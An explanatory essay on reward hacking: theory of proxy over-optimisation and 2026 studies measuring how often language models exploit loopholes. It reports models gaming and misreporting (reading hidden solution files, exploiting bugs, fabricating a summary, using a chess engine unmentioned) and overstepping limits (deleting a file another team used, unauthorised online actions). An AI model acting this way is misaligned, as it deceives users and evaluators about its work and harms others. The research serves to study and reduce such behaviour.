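The definition is so strict that a reversal counts even if the loss is tiny or training would never reach the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the proxy alone, but a designer can't use it to estimate how likely or how serious a failure is.

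### When everything competes for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how optimising a proxy can cause large losses when the things people care about compete for resources. In its model, a set of attributes describes the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little of the other two.

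| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true total rises and then falls below its starting value. At first, the site benefits from giving up some of its plentiful diversity for revenue it lacks. Past the middle row, the same trade does more harm than good, but the proxy doesn't count the lost diversity.

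In this example the total stops falling at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where it can fall much further. It says that optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the person's utility below any level you care to name, given these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of a shared resource.
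- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or costs more than the one before.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or grows without limit, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

I expect the last two assumptions to fail most often in practice, since people do switch off or revise systems that are going badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this too. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource, and the robot wastes nothing, a small enough increase in the proxy score is also a true improvement. The person can then choose a new proxy and repeat the process. Alternatively, the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, but this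 is hard when nobody has a full list of them.

### Choosing the best of n

A proxy can also mislead through plain error, without any trade-off between attributes. Suppose a designer has n candidate answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score, where

proxy = true value + error.

Suppose the true value and the error are independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

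How much of that is real? For independent normal variables with mean 0, the expected true value of a candidate with proxy score u is

u × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

Because the variances here are equal, true value makes up half of the chosen answer's score on average, or about 2.3. The proxy overstates the result by a factor of two, but the choice is still very good, since selecting directly on the true value would have given only 3.24. With a million candidates, the proxy averages about 6.9 and the true value about 3.4, so more selection keeps helping, but with diminishing returns.

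The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The average true value of the chosen answer is then about 0.08 with 1,000 candidates and about 0.003 with a million. Choosing from more candidates mostly finds larger errors. The answer chosen from 1,000 typically has an error of around 40, so its true value has little effect on its score.

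Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They assume that true value and error are independent, and consider candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value grows without limit if the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper bound. If the error has heavy tails and the true value has sufficiently lighter ones, the average falls back to that of a random candidate.

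This matters for a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward for RL. To limit the damage from its errors, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

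where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new and the starting model give to an output x. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not work when the error is heavy-tailed. If some outputs have a huge proxy reward t, a model can produce them in only a fraction c/t of cases and still raise its average reward by about c. As t grows, the KL divergence needed for this shrinks to zero. The model then behaves almost exactly as before, earns a high reward and is no more useful.

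Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme rewards. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, compared with about 6 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers, and would raise the reward by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for those two models, but the reassuring theorems also assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

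### Over-optimising a reward model

In the example with normal errors, the true value never falls as selection increases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it does fall with real reward models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using either best-of-n selection or RL, and measured the gold score throughout.

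The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. A larger β means an earlier peak and a faster fall. For best-of-n selection, the peak comes at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

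Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

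Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using the independent-error model, in which ordinary noise makes the gold score grow more slowly than the proxy but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it improves answers.

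These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

The newest addition concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one can optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons. Their theory treats the problem as choosing among independent normal variables, much like the best-of-n example. The average highest of n such variables grows roughly as √(2 log n), and choosing it costs a KL divergence of roughly log n. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence,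 which explains the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. But M comparisons can tell you about at most 2M answers, so the data set a second limit. Up to constants, the achievable gain is

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). With noise-free labels, the peak gold score followed √log M closely (R² between 0.97 and 0.99). For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish very quickly. Under √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

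All three studies used a model as the judge of true quality. They can detect when a reward model diverges from that judge, but not when the judge itself diverges from what people want. The robot hand exploited a gap between the judge and the real aim, which these curves would not show.

### When hard optimisation still helps

One could reasonably reply that imperfect proxies usually work. OpenAI says this in its account of CoastRunners, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers could usually avoid reward hacking in practice if they took some care. The next section looks at measurements of how often current language models hack their rewards.

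The reply is stronger if one asks only whether optimisation leaves things better than before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this milder sense, a kind of guarantee that Skalse and colleagues' definition almost never allows. Gao and colleagues' formulas also suggest that a developer who overshoots the peak in the gold score may still have a better model than at the start. With best-of-n selection, the gold score returns to its starting level only when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. With RL, the figure is about seven times, if the formula still holds that far out.

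Developers can't locate the peak from the proxy score alone, because that score keeps rising after it. They need another measurement of quality, usually fresh human judgements, which can also be used to improve the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting RL into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round add together. New rounds would help with answers unlike those in the earlier training data, but not with ordinary noise.

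Hard optimisation against a fixed proxy is safest when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value. The five exploits fail the second condition. For example, the NetHack check returned only success or failure, so it could not produce an extreme score. But its errors all occurred in runs where the agent skipped the dungeon, which were much easier to learn than real successes. Limiting the size of the reward doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, because the cheating runs receive the full reward.

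Errors like these in a proxy are also hard to detect from past experience. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one ends up closer to what the designer intended. Earlier agents had trained in the same NetHack environment, with the same flawed check, without finding the hallucination trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent found it because it explored better.

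## How often do current language models exploit gaps in a task?

In tests from 2026, language models exploited gaps in their tasks in under 1% to more than 60% of runs. The rate depended on the model, how hard the task was to do properly, and how clearly the instructions ruled out the shortcut. These figures are rates over fixed sets of tasks, unlike the collected stories.

The models in these tests had already finished training, so they received no reward and their weights didn't change. The CoastRunners agent, by contrast, learned to circle its lagoon because circling brought reward. If a language model still pursues the score in a test, either training left it with that tendency or it takes the score to be what the user wants, and it is often hard to tell which.

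### Eight chances to cheat

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users would not want. In the data-entry setting, the model has to complete a few short tasks and save its answers to a file, but one task description is missing. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. The researchers count it as an exploit if the model invents an answer that passes and doesn't mention the missing description. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found no article to summarise, read the checking program, and made up a summary in the right format.

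In the customer-service setting, the model talks to a friendly customer and an abusive one, both played by another language model. It is instructed to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate its work. The researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link when a bad rating is likely, so a model that forgets the link equally often with both customers scores zero.

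In the two programming settings, the team changed one of the automatic tests for each problem so that only a wrong answer passes it. A program that passes all the tests must therefore get at least one case wrong.

Every model cheated at least occasionally in most of the eight settings. xAI's Grok 4 cheated most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least often. Both companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. The results about what raises and lowers the rate of cheating are likely to stay relevant longer.

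### Planting the loopholes

Deciding which runs contain an exploit can be difficult, because an agent, here a language model that can run commands and edit files, may take hundreds of steps of which only one breaks the rules. Researchers at Meta built a test called HackBench from 169 records of agents at work, with an average of 264 commands each. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a Chinese news report, the best model at finding the offending commands was Claude Opus 5, with an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. F1 falls both when a model misses exploits and when it flags legitimate commands. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run contains an exploit, but the result is still a reason for caution about exploit rates that rely on an AI judge.

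Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid the need for a judge by planting the loopholes themselves, so that software can detect when a model uses one. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, consists of 21 text games, including the word puzzle Wordle and Battleship. Alongside the game, the model gets a simulated file system containing up to two of four loopholes:

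- a hidden file with the solution
- a bug in the game's source code
- a file with the opponent's private instructions
- a file whose contents the opponent will see on every turn, so that the model can try to manipulate it

Each run consists of three games in a row and counts as a hack if the model uses a loophole in any of them. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Wrote to opponent | Average |
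|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Mean of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

The averages range from 8.5% to 28.5%, but they hide large differences between loopholes. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file, yet it used the bug in more than a quarter of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely used the bug but often interfered with its opponent, the reverse of most models. A model's rate on one loophole is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, and a benchmark with only one kind of loophole could rank the models very differently depending on which kind it included.

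Each cell also covers only 25 runs, because five games had a bug and each model played each of them five times. A rate of 28% therefore means 7 runs. Roth and colleagues count any opening of the solution file as a hack, even if the model was just exploring.

Memory also affects how often models exploit gaps. When three models each played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. After using it once, they almost always used it again. A short test may miss this behavior, since a model that behaves well in its first few attempts may not have found the loophole yet.

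### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now commonly use RL to train language models to reason at length in writing before answering. The reward usually comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, such as a set of tests for a program. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model before and after such training. The rate of exploits rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. (A 32% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 13.2%.) The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other RL-trained models, so it may already have learned some of this behavior from them.

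After RL, the exploit rate roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings but rose by only 43% in the others. This would make sense if models learn exploits, or habits that lead to them, while practising on programming problems. But some of the increase comes from greater competence. Before RL, the models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they had fewer chances to cheat.

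*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a shortcut that any model could take. Its tasks describe some trains and ask for a general rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a proper answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The shortcut is to write "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which matches every label but isn't a general rule. A verifier that checks only the labels accepts both answers.

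Helff and colleagues told them apart by renaming all the trains and cars and leaving everything else alone. The rule about red cars still works after this change, but the list fails because train 0 no longer exists. When they tested answers from several models this way, the models trained without this kind of RL, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never took the shortcut. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with it, repeatedly did. Some of their answers looked like rules but were still lists, because they named specific cars, for example "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

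GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides RL, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two identical copies of a base model with the same RL procedure and changed only the verifier. When the verifier checked labels, the model's score gradually rose above its score on the renamed trains, which shows that it was learning the shortcut. When the verifier renamed the trains before checking, the two scores stayed almost equal. This is good evidence that training with a lax verifier can lead a model to exploit it, but the experiment used only one kind of logic puzzle, and the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

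Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call specification gaming "a fundamental challenge arising from RL reasoning training", but a stricter verifier removed the problem in Helff and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that the problem comes from what RL rewards and not from RL itself. Writing such a strict verifier is easy for the train tasks in those experiments, but much harder for most of what people ask of language models.

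### Harder tasks and longer reasoning

Models cheat more when a task is hard to solve honestly. Helff and colleagues used puzzles with 20 levels of difficulty and found 40 shortcuts across all the models in the easier ten levels, compared with 458 in the harder ten. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two other puzzles by adding discs or shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty.

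The effect of letting a model reason for longer is less clear. In the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a much weaker effect across their eight settings. All six models they tested this way cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting. Two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning turned off as they did at any other reasoning level.

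These findings are compatible if extra reasoning helps a model find whatever it is searching for. In a hard logic puzzle, it may help the model find an answer the verifier will accept. In the sales setting, where the model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, it may instead help the model detect that a sale is invalid. The Claude models cheated less in the sales setting when they reasoned for longer, but two models from other companies cheated more.

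### Telling models not to cheat

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to let the model decline a task it can't do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this in the three settings where the task is impossible to complete properly. When they told models to skip any data entry task they couldn't do, the exploit rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for all the others. Permission to give up worked less well on the programming problems. Across all three settings, models from OpenAI and xAI cheated much less when they were allowed to decline, but the other models' rates stayed about the same or rose slightly.

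The team also tried explicitly forbidding the exploit, for example by telling the model not to share the rating link selectively. This lowered the overall rate of cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. Cheating almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less on the programming problems. The researchers point out that people outside a laboratory usually don't know which exploits exist, so they can't name them in advance.

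Roth and colleagues compared prompts that gave only the rules of the game, prompts that added an instruction to follow them, and prompts that explicitly banned hacking. Each step lowered the hack rate for all five models in this experiment, though not to zero. They also put the models under pressure by telling them they would be replaced if they lost. This made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less.

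*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports the largest experiment on instructions, in which 22 models each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. When the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. The kind of cheating also changed, with models searching the web less and using other forbidden shortcuts more often.

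Earlier audits had found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST examined logs from older models on 40 cybersecurity tasks and found four cases of a model solving a task by finding the answer online, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. Kouremetis counted more kinds of cheating and tested different models, so the difference doesn't show that cheating grew by that much.

### The newest models

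In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

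| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with publicly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Because all these models were given the same test, the fall from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 is probably a better sign of progress than any comparison between studies. The fall is still uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for outsiders to check how clear the instructions are. Gray Swan pays for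 these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These low rates don't directly conflict with the earlier studies, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models several versions older, on quite different tasks. The results are evidence against the idea that a model trained heavily with RL must cheat often. They also fit a view that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took after its own tests in July 2026. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), another Chinese news report, the institute thinks cheating depends largely on the particular training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on a model's capability.

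The institute's own figures were higher than Gray Swan's for the same two companies. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. These were again earlier models, and the tasks were probably harder than Gray Swan's. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes some UK tests in 2026 in which agents also went beyond the limits of the test and took unauthorised actions online.

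GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so it is not the chance that the model will cheat on any given task. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average.

### Is it cheating if the instruction is unclear?

On at least one task, an earlier version of Astra took a shortcut in every run. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated another researcher's experiment in which the model plays chess against a top chess program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess", and the model scored only if it won. In all 20 runs, the model used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves. It won 19 games and drew one, and none of its final messages mentioned the engine.

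Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition that described it as what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or tools. With this one change, the model didn't use the engine in any of five runs and lost every game. Hoang next looked for the shortest wording that worked, trying 41 versions three times each and the best five another ten times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" alone reduced engine use to one run in ten.

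Hoang argues that the original experiment was unfair to the model. Developers train these models to use tools, so a model might reasonably count the tools on its computer as part of its ability. A test should distinguish failing to guess an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a stated one.

The strongest evidence for this view is that the model stopped using the engine even though it meant losing. A model trying to win by any means would have kept using it. The model didn't mention the engine, which could suggest that it knew it was doing something wrong, but it might also have thought the engine was allowed and not worth mentioning. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing your own moves.

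Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objects that a system that needs such precise wording is dangerous anyway. An experimenter can try dozens of phrasings to see which one works, but someone who wants real work done has to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant. This seems right to me for users, but it doesn't answer Hoang's question about what the model understood.

"Cheating" usually implies that the player knows the rules, whereas "exploit" depends on the purpose of the task and not on the model's intentions. The engine's wins were exploits whatever the model understood, because they did not measure how well the model plays chess. Whether the model understood the rules matters mainly for the remedy, since clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding but may not stop a model that knowingly ignores a rule.

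Some of the measured cheating is unlikely to be misunderstanding, because the tasks leave very little room for it. Nobody who asks for a summary of an article wants a summary of one that doesn't exist. Helff and colleagues explicitly ask for a rule that captures the pattern, so answering with a list of trains is not a fair reading of their prompt.

Other settings are more open to dispute. If a user asks for a program that passes a set of tests and one test is wrong, passing it anyway is arguably what the user asked for. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' multiple-choice settings, the prompt includes a statement that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer, which the model may take as a hint about what the user wants. These two kinds of setting had two of the three highest average exploit rates in the study. The researchers acknowledge that some of their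 settings may be ambiguous, but reply that in most settings at least one model had a low rate. This shows that a model can find the intended reading, but not that the other reading is unreasonable.

On Dreadnode's tasks, explicit prohibitions removed about three-quarters of the cheating. The remaining quarter happened even though the prompt had spelled out what was forbidden, so misunderstanding the rules can explain at most about three-quarters of the original cheating. The true share is probably smaller, because the strictest prompt also threatened automatic failure, which could discourage a model that had understood the rules all along.

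Seeing other models cheat can also change a model's idea of what is allowed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was still empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. These agents had some reason to think that cheating was fine, as a new employee might in the same position. That reason is much weaker when the record shows that the cheat was rejected, yet most agents copied rejected cheats too.

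## Which solution does training choose when many fit the data?

In the train puzzles, a verifier that checked only the labels accepted both a general rule and a list of trains. A similar problem can occur even when the score has no loophole. A model can learn from correct answers and do well on new examples from the same source, yet rely on a rule that fails elsewhere. Which rule it learns depends on factors such as the random starting weights, the network's design and how the data represent each feature.

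### Same score, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study training pipelines, the whole process that turns data into a finished model. They call a pipeline under-specified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that the model did not train on.

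One example from D'Amour and colleagues doesn't involve a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person passes the disease on and D is how many days they stay infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But under the standard model they use, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

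In a more familiar failure, the shortcut improves the training score. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew and the photograph didn't show. If so, the best possible score on that data required using the ink, and every retrained copy should have the same fault. In an under-specified pipeline, by contrast, some model with the right rule scores just as well, but training may return a different one.

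D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They confirmed that the copies did equally well on an ordinary test, then gave them stress tests that resembled conditions in use. In one experiment, 50 copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

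Ten copies of a model checked photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference. In a similar experiment on skin conditions, accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that difference.

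D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three designs. All had similar scores on the ordinary test data. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need watching, so the time of a blood test reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. When the team shifted the times and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the networks did worse and their scores varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in patients' records. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test data, so a good score didn't require that information.

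### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even larger spread on a language task. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

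On ordinary held-out examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

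The copies averaged only 19% on the swapped pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. Chance affected how far each copy relied on word overlap, but most leaned toward it, so solutions that rely on it must be more numerous or easier for training to reach. McCoy and colleagues instead suggest that the loss has many low points equally attractive to training, which would make the choice among them arbitrary. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which the copies that used syntax and those that used word overlap lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

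### Do newer language models vary as much?

Some variation between seeds is only noise from a finite test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much is real, using 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but only about 0.21 points reflected real differences in quality. For the larger size, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, and nearly all of it reflected real differences. Noise this small could not produce the 66-point range that McCoy and colleagues found. Both sets of results come from BERT, which is now several generations old.

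Recent studies of complete pretraining runs seem more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 runs of small language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), and found that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different random seeds disagree about the next token (a word or part of one). Larger models came back into agreement late in training, but smaller ones never did.

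Models that make the same next-token predictions can still learn a new task very differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. The training text contained geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but no coordinates. Each model then learned a new task about angles between cities. In every training question for this task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups.

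The 278 models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and the median model scored 89% on new questions of the kind they were trained on. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Choosing models by pretraining loss would hardly have helped find those 15, because the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of them.

Yang and Park then tried to repair two poor models. Training them to imitate a good model's outputs left their accuracy on mixed questions at 7%, while training them to imitate its internal activity raised it to about 28%. The good model had apparently arranged the cities internally in a more useful way that its outputs barely showed. Copying internal activity also improved generalisation in two real language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

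There is little evidence from larger models because repeating a training run is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. The training method it studied had effects in the same direction for every seed in each category of practical task, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. This fits the older pattern, in which broad scores are stable across seeds but narrower abilities vary, though three seeds are too few to show how often a large model will be an outlier.

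### An example with two features

A very small model shows how training can settle on a bad rule with no noise and no mistake in the labels. Suppose a model predicts a target from two features, x₁ and x₂:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The target always equals x₁. In the training data, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the prediction is (w₁ + 3w₂)x₁. The average squared error is then

L = m(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²

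where m is the average of x₁². The error is zero whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The weights 1 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0 and 1/3, or −2 and 1.

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to these slopes:

∂L/∂w₁ = 2m(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)

∂L/∂w₂ = 6m(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)

The second slope is always three times the first, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ stays at three times w₁ throughout training. Substituting w₂ = 3w₁ into w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 gives 10w₁ = 1, so with small enough steps training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3.

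When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, the prediction is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, which is correct, but 90% of it comes from x₂. If x₂ drops to zero in use, perhaps because a sensor fails, the prediction falls to 0.1 while the target is still 1. Testing on held-out data would not reveal this problem, because x₂ is also three times x₁ in that data.

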